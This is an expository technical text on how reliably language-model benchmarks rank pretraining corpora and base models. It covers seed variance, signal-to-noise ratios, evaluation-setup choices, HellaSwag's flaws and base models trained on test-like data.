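Even with unlimited questions, a developer would not know how much a score would change if the same recipe were run again. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured this by training ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens, varying only the random starting weights. The table shows some of their results in percentage points. The sampling error is one standard error, calculated by dividing their published 95% interval by 1.96. The last column is the rank correlation between a model's score and its progress through training, which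 is 1 if the score never falls.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between seeds | Sampling error | Correlation with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| MMLU, lettered | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
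| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 0.79 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 0.56 |

A developer comparing two corpora on a fixed benchmark mostly needs to know how much scores vary with the random seed. On ARC Challenge, two runs with identical data but different seeds would differ by more than 2.2 points about one time in 20. On HellaSwag, they would differ by more than 0.6 points about as often.

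Madaan and colleagues correctly conclude that variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% interval, but they are comparing one standard deviation with almost two standard errors. When one standard deviation is compared with one standard error, the seed affects scores more than the choice of questions does on five benchmarks, including lettered MMLU, TriviaQA and the MATH problem set.

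Their figures may also be too low, because all ten models read the data in the same order. In DataDecide, the seed also changed the data order, and the standard deviation reached 2 points for some corpora, though the models were smaller. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeated fine-tuning runs varied about twice as much as expected from sampling error alone.

Continuous scores were usually steadier. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the share of solved HumanEval problems with the loss on a correct program, the correlation between the score and training progress rose from 0.79 to 0.98. On GSM8K, however, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.30.

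They summarized each benchmark's reliability by dividing its mean score by the standard deviation between seeds. This ratio is flawed because a high mean raises it without showing that the benchmark can distinguish a good model from a bad one. Lettered MMLU, on which the models had learned almost nothing, gets 52, while ARC Challenge gets 46.

### A better signal-to-noise ratio

*Signal and Noise*, the Allen Institute study, replaces the mean score with the spread between models. Take a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute, with scores $m_1, m_2, \dots$ and mean $\bar m$. The signal is the gap between the best and worst of them relative to the mean:

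$$\text{signal}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}$$

The noise comes from the last $n$ checkpoints of a single run. If their scores are $s_1,\dots,s_n$ with mean $\bar s$, then

$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{\bar s}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. Suppose 25 models average 40% on a benchmark, the best scores 44% and the worst 34%. The signal is the 10-point gap divided by the average, 10/40, or 0.25. If the last checkpoints of one model average 40% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the noise is 0.8/40, or 0.02, and the ratio is 0.25/0.02, or 12.5.

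Measuring noise across neighbouring checkpoints takes only one training run. To test this shortcut, the researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that fluctuated a lot between late checkpoints also varied a lot between these runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

The full study evaluates several hundred models, from 60 million to 32 billion parameters, on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. The models include those from DataDecide, the ladder models used for forecasting, and the last 30 checkpoints of four Olmo 2 models.

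On DataDecide's corpora, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, so it accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise predicted decision accuracy well alone. HellaSwag scores hardly fluctuate, but the scores for different corpora are very close together. On ARC Challenge, the scores for different corpora are further apart, but a single 1B model's score varied over a range of 1.7 points during its last 30 checkpoints.

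The table gives the ratio for 1B models and the decision accuracy of 150M models, first with each benchmark's usual score and then with bits per byte on the correct answers.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
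| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |

Noise alone can produce a gap between the best and worst model. If 25 equally good models differed only by noise as large as that between neighbouring checkpoints, the best and worst would typically be about four standard deviations apart. A ratio of 4 is therefore compatible with no signal. Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) and GSM8K both have ratios below 4 under their usual scores, and ranking corpora by the scores of 150M models on these benchmarks is about as accurate as guessing.

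A high signal-to-noise ratio at one model size doesn't guarantee that models will rank in the same order at another size, either. SQuAD separates the 1B models cleanly, but the 150M models' ranking on it matches the 1B ranking for only 60% of model pairs.

The formula may also fit these data too well, because the researchers compared more than 20 measures of spread and kept the one that correlated best with decision accuracy. This is a minor worry, since they report that many of the other measures gave similar results.

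Noise also limits the accuracy of forecasts. When the researchers used the ladder models to predict the 13B Olmo 2 model's scores on 30 tasks, the forecast error correlated at 0.65 with the noise in that model's scores over its last checkpoints. If a model's score varies by 2% at the end of training, a forecast within 0.5% of the final checkpoint's score is accurate partly by luck.

### Dropping subtasks, averaging and rescoring

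The study tests three ways to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. The simplest is to drop the noisy parts of a benchmark. The researchers ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by this ratio and added them one at a time, best first. The best 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On a benchmark written by a language model, the best six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points.

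More questions don't always make a better test, but choosing which to keep is easy to get wrong. Madaan and colleagues tried published subsets of 100 questions, which had been picked to reproduce the full score using a statistical method developed for testing people. With the HellaSwag subset, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 to more than 2 points. The MMLU result may also be partly due to selection, because the study that reported it measured the ratios and the decision accuracy on the same family of models.

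The researchers suspected that the noisy subjects contain more faulty questions. An earlier audit had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 noisiest. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence. Either way, dropping 41 subjects changes what the benchmark covers.

The second remedy is to average a model's score over its last few checkpoints. Averaging this way for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when the corpora were ranked by the 60M models' mean score across all 30 tasks. Gains on single benchmarks were mostly under 2 points, and a few benchmarks got slightly worse. Averaging the small models' scores over checkpoints also lowered forecast error on 20 of the 30 tasks. The method helps teams that want to stop runs early, because at almost any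 point in training, a moving average of the scores predicted the final ranking better than the latest score did.

The last remedy, scoring by bits per byte, had by far the largest effect. It raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and lowered forecast error on 73%. The biggest gains came on mathematics and code.

These gains come partly from changing the target. The study's formula for decision accuracy applies the same score to the small and the large models, so the right-hand column of the table shows how well bits per byte at 150M predicts bits per byte at 1B. This is easier than predicting which 1B model will solve more problems. The result still matters to a team whose 1B models can't do the task yet, because the accuracy of those models isn't a meaningful target either. Bits per byte sometimes made forecasts much worse, raising the error on SQuAD from 7.6% to 27.8%.

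### OlmoBaseEval

The Allen Institute put these ideas into practice in OlmoBaseEval (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The suite has 43 tasks, roughly four times as many as the team used for Olmo 2.

With so many tasks, the team needed averages that would respond to changes in the training data. A new source of code, for instance, should change the average code score, but it might not change the score on any particular programming benchmark. To form the groups, the team collected 23,000 scores from 70 open models and used an algorithm that repeatedly merged the benchmarks that ranked those models most similarly. The team then moved some tasks by hand so that each group used one format, which produced six groups: multiple-choice science, other multiple-choice subjects, short written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code.

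The algorithm sorted the benchmarks partly by format instead of subject. Tests with written answers ranked models much as cloze tests did, and both ranked them differently from multiple-choice tests answered by letter. The team therefore made lettered multiple-choice versions of five written-answer tests, using a stronger model to write the wrong options. This also kept the checking program from rejecting correct answers that weren't on its list.

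Next the team measured noise, using the last 50 checkpoints of the 13B Olmo 2 model, and signal, using ten other base models trained with similar compute. It made these changes:

- It stopped using samples of 1,000 questions and ran the full benchmarks where it could.
- It removed BoolQ, because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. If 60% of the right answers were yes, such a swing could move the score between 60% and 40% without any change in knowledge.
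- It took CruxEval, which asks for the input or output of a piece of code, out of the code average. The team considered the skill important and kept watching it separately, but its noise would have swamped the other tasks.

The suite has an Easy version and a Main version because no single set of scores works across the whole range of model sizes. The Easy suite, for models up to about 1 billion parameters, measures bits per byte on the correct answers, including human-written solutions to mathematics and programming problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the solutions for 16 programming languages that had no published ones. The Easy suite shows differences between models with 190 million parameters, whereas the Main suite shows no improvement even in a 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens.

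The Main suite is for the full run and for midtraining, a shorter stage at the end on selected high-quality data. It uses accuracy for multiple choice and pass@k for mathematics and code. On several tasks, $k$ is 16, the number of attempts per problem in the team's reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues had observed that pass@16 was roughly the most that such training could reach. More samples also reduced the noise.

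This division only makes sense if models that do better on the Easy suite also do better on the Main suite. Ettinger and colleagues checked and found that the two rankings generally agreed. Their check links bits per byte to accuracy, whereas *Signal and Noise* reports gains from using bits per byte but leaves that link open.

### Tests that the developers did not look at

A team that consults the same 39 tasks for months may end up with data tailored to those tasks. The Allen Institute had already held out some tests for Olmo 2, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* urged all developers to do the same and say which tests they held out. For Olmo 3, the team held out four tests and didn't run them on the model until after its release: MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Math, LBPP (a programming test), and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of difficult tasks).

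The table pairs each held-out test with the development group it resembles. It covers three models with 32 billion parameters each: Olmo 3, its predecessor, and Marin, an open base model from a Stanford project.

| | Olmo 3 | Olmo 2 | Marin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, development average | 61.9 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| DeepMind Math, held out | 29.6 | 22.0 | 26.7 |
| Code, development average | 39.7 | 20.5 | 30.8 |
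| LBPP, held out | 21.8 | 8.2 | 17.3 |

Olmo 3's improvement over Olmo 2 carries over well to held-out tests. In mathematics, it gains 8.0 points on the development tests and 7.6 on the held-out one, DeepMind Math. Its lead over Marin carries over less well, falling from 12.6 points on the development average for mathematics to 2.9 on DeepMind Math. The team's data may have suited the tests it was tracking, or DeepMind Math may require other skills, but one held-out test per subject is too few to tell which.

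### The floor and the ceiling

A benchmark can fail to separate models because it is too hard or too easy for them. The results for Olmo 3 and 11 other large base models include clear examples of both.

On a set of 180 LeetCode programming problems, seven of the 12 models score 2% or less. Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, gets 1.2% and Llama 3.1 70B gets 0.2%, although Llama leads by 25 points on HumanEval. Scores this close to zero mostly reflect accidents, such as whether a model handles the prompt well.

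On the lettered version of SQuAD, 11 of the 12 models score between 95.7% and 98.2%. With scores this high, the remaining errors may come from faulty questions as much as from the models. Olmo 3 comes first on SQuAD but trails Qwen 2.5 32B by 9 points on the science subjects of MMLU.

When models score near the floor of a benchmark, a continuous score, the cloze format or more samples can help, but near the ceiling a team usually needs harder questions. Models move from floor to ceiling as they improve, so each benchmark is useful only for part of their development. A low signal-to-noise ratio shows that models are outside a benchmark's useful range, but not whether the benchmark is too hard or too easy for them.

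### Ling 2.0 and merged checkpoints

The Chinese company Ant Group chose benchmarks somewhat differently for Ling 2.0, a family of base models with 16 billion to 1 trillion parameters. According to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), its developers kept a benchmark only if its scores were stable during training and it ranked models in much the same order before and after post-training. They tried to repair benchmarks that failed by using a lightly worded instruction or a fill-in-the-blank format. The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't cover the second requirement, since a benchmark can have a high ratio while separating base models by a skill that fine-tuning would soon give to all of them.

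The Ling developers reduce noise by merging checkpoints and using pass@k, a method explained in *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Merging means averaging the weights of the last $N$ checkpoints and testing the resulting model, while training continues from the unmerged weights. *Signal and Noise* instead averages the checkpoints' scores. If the random errors in the checkpoints' weights were independent, merging would divide their variance by $N$. The real reduction is presumably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training.

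Merging checkpoints from the middle of a run also has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so a merged checkpoint gives a better idea of how good the model would be if training were wound down at that point. The Ling developers replaced the final learning-rate cut with a merge of 32 checkpoints, which scored 1 to 2 points higher on average in their comparison.

The case for pass@k is less straightforward. With $n$ samples and a probability $p$ of solving a given problem, Wang and colleagues approximate the variance of the estimate as

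$$\frac{k^2(1-p)^{2(k-1)}\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

This variance is tiny for a problem that the model usually solves. But with $p = 0.05$, $k = 16$ and $n = 32$, it is about 0.08, which is more than the variance of a single attempt, about 0.05. The formula multiplies the variance of the estimated $p$ by the square of the slope of pass@k, and the same slope scales any small difference between two models. So on a single problem, pass@k can't separate two similar models better than the plain success rate over the same $n$ samples. It helps by giving more weight to hard problems, where a developing base model has the most room to improve. Much of the reduction in noise comes from drawing many samples.

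Combining checkpoint merging with pass@16 works in practice. Wang and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose on GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP during a training run of 1 trillion tokens, again by rank correlation with training progress. For their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the average correlation was 0.65 with single checkpoints and one attempt. It rose to 0.73 with five merged checkpoints, 0.72 with pass@16, and 0.81 with both. In a separate test, merging did not help on MMLU, where the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

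Rising curves are only indirect evidence, because averaging makes almost any curve smoother. Merging may also matter less at the end of a run. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares various merges for a base model with the single checkpoint its developers had selected. The best-ranked merges were slightly better in German and slightly worse in English, by less than 0.3 accuracy points.

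### A competition to design early tests

In 2025, TII, the Abu Dhabi institute behind the Falcon models, held a public competition on this problem at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) asked entrants for tests of scientific knowledge that give a useful signal within the first 200 billion training tokens. The organizers supplied checkpoints of models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, each in a deep and a wide version. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective by organizers and winners, reports that 128 teams registered and 12 submitted a valid entry.

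The overall score had three parts. Signal quality counted for 50% and measured how smoothly the curves rose. Scientific compliance counted for 40% and measured the average lead of a 1B model trained on a science-heavy mixture over one trained only on web text. Ranking consistency counted for 10% and measured whether the same version, deep or wide, kept scoring higher on the test up to 1 trillion tokens.

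Cloze MMLU was the baseline, and it was hard to beat. A team called Shaikespear scored 0.73 with it, 0.75 with a cloze version of MMLU-Pro, and 0.76 with SciKnowEval, an existing science benchmark. The team's own collection of university exam questions scored only 0.35, probably because many questions used symbols that the original exam had defined elsewhere. HellaSwag had excellent curves but no scientific compliance, because both 1B models did equally well on it.

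Continuous scores gave mixed results. When Shaikespear replaced accuracy on MMLU-Pro with the log probability of the correct answer, the overall score fell from 0.75 to 0.63. Two other winning teams compared the correct answer with the wrong ones. Morai subtracted the average log probability of the wrong options from that of the correct answer, and Noor subtracted the log probability of the most probable wrong option.

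This appears to contradict the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that including the wrong options weakens a score's link with compute, but the two studies used scores for different purposes. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises as the model gets better at scientific prose in general, which makes it useful for tracking compute. The competition rewarded tests that distinguish knowledge from fluency, which requires including the wrong options.

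Morai's new score alone reached 0.72, no better than accuracy on the baseline. The improvement to 0.80 came from keeping only the half of the questions on which the probability of the right answer had risen most during training. Noor likewise kept only questions on which its score trended upward.

A test made of questions that improved in past runs will show a rising curve on those runs. The organizers withheld some checkpoints to discourage overfitting, but these came from the same competition's models. A stronger check would be to choose the questions using one set of training runs and test whether they rank new corpora correctly on another. The competition came closest to this with ranking consistency, but that part had the smallest weight, and each test ranked only two models of each size.

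## Two evaluation setups that ranked the same models in nearly opposite order

Researchers at the University of Oslo found that changing how benchmarks were run nearly reversed the ranking of six Norwegian base models. Each model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The models differ only in their pretraining corpus. Four of the corpora are collections of Norwegian web pages. The other two are English text translated into Norwegian by the translation models OPUS-MT and Tower-9B. They come from *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026), a project that machine-translated text into 36 languages.

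Qian and colleagues scored all six models on the multiple-choice tasks of NorEval, a Norwegian benchmark, using two setups. Both put five solved examples in the prompt, tried several wordings of each task and kept the highest score. They differed in five other ways:

| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Lettered |
| Score | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Correction for answer length | None | Divide by number of characters |
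| Common scale for the tasks | Rescale so that chance is 0 | Z-score |
| Averaging | Within each category of task, then across categories | Across all tasks |

A z-score is a model's score on a task minus the task's average over all models and checkpoints, divided by the standard deviation. This gives equal weight to a task on which every model is guessing and one that separates the models clearly.

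At the end of training, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.6. This measure takes every pair of models and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$). For $n$ models,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six models make 15 pairs, so −0.6 means that the setups ranked 3 pairs in the same order and 12 in opposite orders. MADLAD-400, one of the web collections, came first under setup A and last under setup B, while the two translated corpora moved from the bottom to the top. A team would have concluded from setup A that translated text is a poor substitute for native Norwegian, and the opposite from setup B. This mattered in practice to the Oslo researchers, because three of the five had also worked on the translated corpora.

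The example changes five things at once, so it can't show which of them reversed the order. The length correction is an unlikely cause, since every answer in the lettered format is a single letter. The lettered format is a more likely cause, because models this small have rarely learned to use letters. Scoring that format by answer probability adds another problem, because a model can score higher just by giving the four letters more probability overall. Suppose one model gives the letters a total probability of 0.8, split evenly, and so scores 0.20. Another gives them a total of 0.4, with 0.16 on the correct letter and 0.08 on each of the others. It scores only 0.16, even though it favors the correct answer and the first model doesn't.

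Setup A also has faults, since it favours short answers and hides gradual progress. Neither ranking is very reliable, and the study includes no larger models trained on the same corpora that could show which ranking was more accurate.

### From FineWeb to FineTasks

Qian and colleagues have no correct ranking to compare against, so they judge a setup by whether its scores are dependable. They took their criteria from Hugging Face's work on web datasets, which used them to choose tasks.

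The first of these datasets was FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of cleaning the text by training more than 70 small models, most of them on about 28 billion tokens. The team needed benchmarks that could distinguish good data from bad that early in training, so it looked for ones whose scores varied little between models trained on different random samples of the same data, rose almost steadily during training and were above chance. It set no numerical thresholds for these criteria. The eight benchmarks it chose included HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU.

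Hugging Face set them when it moved on to other languages, where many tests are machine translations of doubtful quality. *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes how the team trained 49 models with about 1.5 billion parameters and used them to examine 185 tasks in nine languages, from Chinese to Swahili. The team kept 96 of the tasks as a collection called FineTasks. A test that worked in one language often failed in another, even when the same method had produced both translations. For XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the team tried four Chinese versions before it found a reliable one, which was the only one that native speakers had written.

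*GneissWeb* (2025) describes using similar criteria to pick 11 tasks for testing models trained on about 35 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues had independently begun to measure how steadily scores rise.

### Three criteria for a dependable score

The Oslo study applies three criteria to complete setups rather than to individual tasks. In the formulas below, $s_{f,t}$ is model $f$'s score under a setup at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ is the last checkpoint.

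Monotonicity is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the tokens seen so far ($p_{f,t}$) and the score, averaged over the set of models $F$:

$$\text{monotonicity} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\rho\big[(p_{f,1},\dots,p_{f,T}),\,(s_{f,1},\dots,s_{f,T})\big]$$

A model that scores 30, 32, 31, 35 and 36 at five checkpoints has one neighbouring pair out of order, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a total gain of half a point can still give a correlation of 1.

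Distance from chance, which the study calls non-randomness, compares the best final score with what guessing would earn, in units of noise:

$$\text{distance from chance} = \frac{\max_{f} s_{f,T}-b}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $b$ is the chance level and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last five checkpoints, averaged over the models. If the best model ends at 40% on a test where random guessing scores 25%, and $\hat\sigma$ is 0.5 points, the distance is 30.

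Ranking consistency asks whether a comparison made at one checkpoint still holds at the next. For models with the same training budget, it is the average Kendall correlation between neighbouring rankings $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i+1}$ over the $m$ checkpoints in the second half of training:

$$\text{ranking consistency} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\tau(\pi_i,\pi_{i+1})$$

With six models, one swap between neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.87.

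A team choosing between corpora cares most about ranking consistency, but it has been the hardest criterion to enforce. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) required a monotonicity of at least 0.5 and a distance from chance of at least 3, with noise measured across four training runs with different seeds. They also calculated ranking consistency, but could not find a reliable threshold, so they didn't use it to select tasks. Some of the 84 tasks they kept, out of 197, score very low on it. In Turkish, the reading comprehension test Belebele has a consistency of 0.09, which means only about 55% of pairs of models kept their order from one checkpoint to the next, when chance alone would give 50%.

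The criteria can also conflict. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, used a similar analysis to pick tests for a small Hindi model. They kept Hindi MMLU and MILU, a set of Indian exam questions, although the model never reached 5 points above chance on either. They dropped COPA because its scores fluctuated too much, even though the model had reached 5 points above chance on it after 21 billion tokens.

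Even a perfectly consistent ranking in small runs may not hold for bigger models. Hugging Face called consistency within small runs a necessary condition for consistency at larger scale, but acknowledged that it isn't sufficient. DataDecide's decision accuracy is a stronger test because it measures how well the ranking matches results from larger models.

### Which choices won

Qian and colleagues ran the comparison on 26 models with 2 billion parameters, trained on six or seven corpora in each of four languages: Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They tested 11 checkpoints of each model on 80 tasks in total. They varied eight choices, five of which appear in the table of the two Norwegian setups. The other three are the number of solved examples, how to combine several wordings of a prompt, and, for written answers, whether the model always takes the most probable token or samples at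 random. Multiple-choice tasks alone had 1,488 setups. Running the small models took about 11,000 GPU hours. Computing the criteria for every setup then took five minutes on an ordinary processor.

For each choice, they compared pairs of otherwise identical setups and calculated how often each option did better on each of the three criteria. They averaged these three shares to get the option's win rate. They then repeated this on three larger models: Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Apertus (8 billion) and the European model Prelude (9 billion).

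| Option | Win rate, 2B models (%) | Win rate, larger models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 37 |
| Cloze format | 76 | 61 |
| Lettered format | 20 | 38 |
| Only one wording of the prompt | 37 | 35 |
| Z-score rescaling | 39 | 49 |

For the 2B models, prompts with five solved examples beat prompts with none in 70% of comparisons, and the advantage was clearest in monotonicity (84%). Five examples also did better for the larger models. Averaging over tasks or over categories made little difference.

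The recipe for a small model is therefore to use cloze scoring with five examples and several wordings of each prompt, divide the answer's probability by its length in characters, rescale so that chance is 0, and average over tasks. Qian and colleagues assembled this recipe by taking the best option for each choice separately. It ranked sixth among the 264 setups available in all four languages, with an overall score of 0.93. The winner scored 0.95 and differed only in its rescaling. Setup A follows the recipe's format but not its score, and setup B does the reverse.

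The evidence for dividing by character count is weaker than the evidence for the other high-impact choices. The study includes it among them because three methods of comparison mostly agreed on it. But in Finnish, French and Spanish, the researchers had answer probability, the best score, only in its length-corrected form. Any setup that used that score in those languages therefore also used the correction, which made the correction look better in two of the three methods. In the pairwise comparison, which avoids this problem, the correction won only 55% of the time.

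### What to check again as models grow

Solved examples and multiple prompts seem safe at every model size the study covers, but the answer format and scoring method need rechecking at larger sizes. Accuracy won 53% of the comparisons on monotonicity for the larger models, up from 9% for the small ones, and the lettered format won 71% on ranking consistency, up from 33%. On the Norwegian tasks, the hybrid format, which lists the options but scores their full text, did better than either cloze or letters. Correcting for how probable an answer is without the question had helped the small models score clearly above chance, but it won only 17% of the comparisons on that criterion for the larger models.

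The order of the complete setups changed a good deal too. Between the small and the larger models, the rank correlation of the setups' overall scores was 0.66 for Finnish but only 0.30 for Norwegian. The setups at the top mostly stayed there, but those in the middle moved around, so a setup with respectable results at 2 billion parameters may not have them at 8 billion.

The researchers treat these changes as suggestive. With three models, the Kendall correlation between two neighbouring rankings can only be −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. The three models also differ in architecture, training data and length of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

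All four languages are European and use the Latin alphabet. The comparison of formats uses only 24 tasks, and the results for written answers come from Norwegian alone. Hugging Face had applied the same criteria to Arabic, Thai and Telugu, so the criteria have been tried on a wider range of languages than the recipe has. The study doesn't test whether dividing by the number of characters suits Chinese, where one character can be a whole word.

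### Criteria that a score can meet too easily

A score can do well on a criterion without carrying more information, as Qian and colleagues found in their own results. In 672 pairs of setups, they compared keeping the best score over several wordings of a prompt with taking the average. Keeping the best gave a greater distance from chance in 80% of pairs. But the highest of several noisy scores is higher than their average even when a model is only guessing, and the formula for distance from chance uses the chance level for a single prompt. After 2 billion tokens of training, when the models had learned very little, the best wording already scored 3.0 points above the average. The gap was 5.3 points at the end of training, so more than half of it may have been there from the start.

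The same criterion probably overrates answer probability even more. The study sets the chance level of this score at 0, and almost any fluent model scores far above that. In the earlier example about submerging oneself in water, the model gave "Whirlpool bath" a log probability of −13.5. Dividing that by the answer's 14 characters and converting the result back into a probability gives 0.38. Without the question, the log probability was −18.0, which still gives 0.28, so most of the score's distance from 0 has nothing to do with answering the question.

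This matters little for the 2B models, where answer probability also won 92% of comparisons on each of the other two criteria. For the larger models, it won only 44% on monotonicity and 52% on ranking consistency. Its overall win rate was 63%, so it must have won more than 90% on distance from chance, where it has a built-in advantage. Without that criterion, answer probability has no clear lead for the larger models.

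A score for how well models predict commas in Norwegian newspapers would rise smoothly, be well above chance and probably rank corpora the same way at every checkpoint. It would meet all three criteria but be a poor reason to choose a corpus. Specialists in testing distinguish reliability, which means that a measurement gives steady results, from validity, which means that it measures what it is supposed to. Qian and colleagues present their recipe as a way to get an informative signal, and likewise warn that a setup could meet all three criteria while measuring a narrow ability or missing differences in the data that matter later.

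### HellaSwag without the questions

HellaSwag is a real test with this problem, even though it is one of the best tests available by the criteria above. In *FineWeb2*, its translations had a monotonicity of 0.97 in Russian and 0.96 in French, and a ranking consistency of 0.97 in Arabic and Chinese and 1.00 in Hindi. Fatimah and colleagues also kept it because its scores rose smoothly.

The test is supposed to measure common sense. *HellaSwag* (2019) introduces it with the example of a woman chasing a dog outside to give it a bath. A reader who knows about dogs and baths can tell what is likely to happen next. The right endings come from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow. An early GPT model generated the wrong ones, and a filter kept those that the language models of the time misclassified as right.

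Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public set. It flagged 40% for ungrammatical prompts and 21% for having more than one equally good answer. It also flagged bad grammar among the wrong endings in 39% of questions, but in the right ending in only 6%. These figures depend on how readily Claude flagged problems, and an earlier check of 300 questions found errors in 36%. Questions with two good answers may not distort a comparison much, since they lower every model's score. A difference in grammar between right and wrong endings is worse, because it lets a model score points by avoiding bad English.

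The researchers then removed the context and gave ten models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Adding up the published shares gives each model's accuracy with and without the context, in percent. These are the results for six of the ten, all scored by likelihood:

| Model | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 62 |
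| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70 | 52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 44 |
| Pythia 1B | 46 | 37 |

Llama scores 37 points above the 25% expected from guessing when it sees the context and 22 points above when it doesn't, so well over half of its apparent common sense remains without any context to reason about. The ranking also barely changes: removing the context reverses the order of only one pair among the ten models, and those two were about a point apart with it. These models differ so much in quality that nearly any measure of fluency would rank them this way, so the result may not hold for corpora of similar quality. But it shows that a team can't tell from a stable HellaSwag ranking which ability the ranking reflects.

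HellaSwag seems to measure a mixture of fluency and common sense, in proportions that nobody controls. Chizhov and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that it doesn't accurately measure common-sense reasoning and that nobody should use it in its current state. A model can choose the same ending with or without the context because the right ending is both the more natural sentence and the one that fits, and the context still adds 22 points to the strongest models' scores.

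The mixture has influenced decisions about training data. While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues noticed that models trained on an older dataset, C4, still did better on HellaSwag, which they considered one of their least noisy tests. They tried C4's cleaning rules one by one and compared the HellaSwag scores. The rule that drops lines without closing punctuation gave the largest gain of any single rule but removed about 30% of the text. The other rules together gave a larger gain and removed only about 7%. Rules like these remove malformed text, and a model trained on cleaner text may simply get better at rejecting malformed endings. A gain on HellaSwag alone is therefore weak evidence that the cleaner corpus is better for other purposes, though it may well be.

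Chizhov and colleagues offer a repaired version, GoldenSwag, with the 1,525 questions that passed all their filters. The smaller models score below chance on it when the context is removed, partly because the filters had excluded every question that at least seven of the same ten models could answer without the context. GoldenSwag has only 15% of the original questions, so its sampling error is about 2.6 times as large, or 1.3 points instead of 0.5 for a model that gets half of them right. A team comparing two similar corpora might be unable to separate them with GoldenSwag even if the original test could.

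## Base models trained on test-like data

Many recent base models are trained on more than ordinary text such as web pages, books and code, despite what the term "base model" suggests. Developers now also add question-answer pairs, instructions with responses, and worked solutions written by other models to the training data, often in the last stage of pretraining.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) draws on developers' own reports for examples of base models trained on test-like data. Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo were pretrained partly on instruction data. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing benchmark scores. Leaderboards list all of these as base models, although some have been trained on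 far more test-like data than others.

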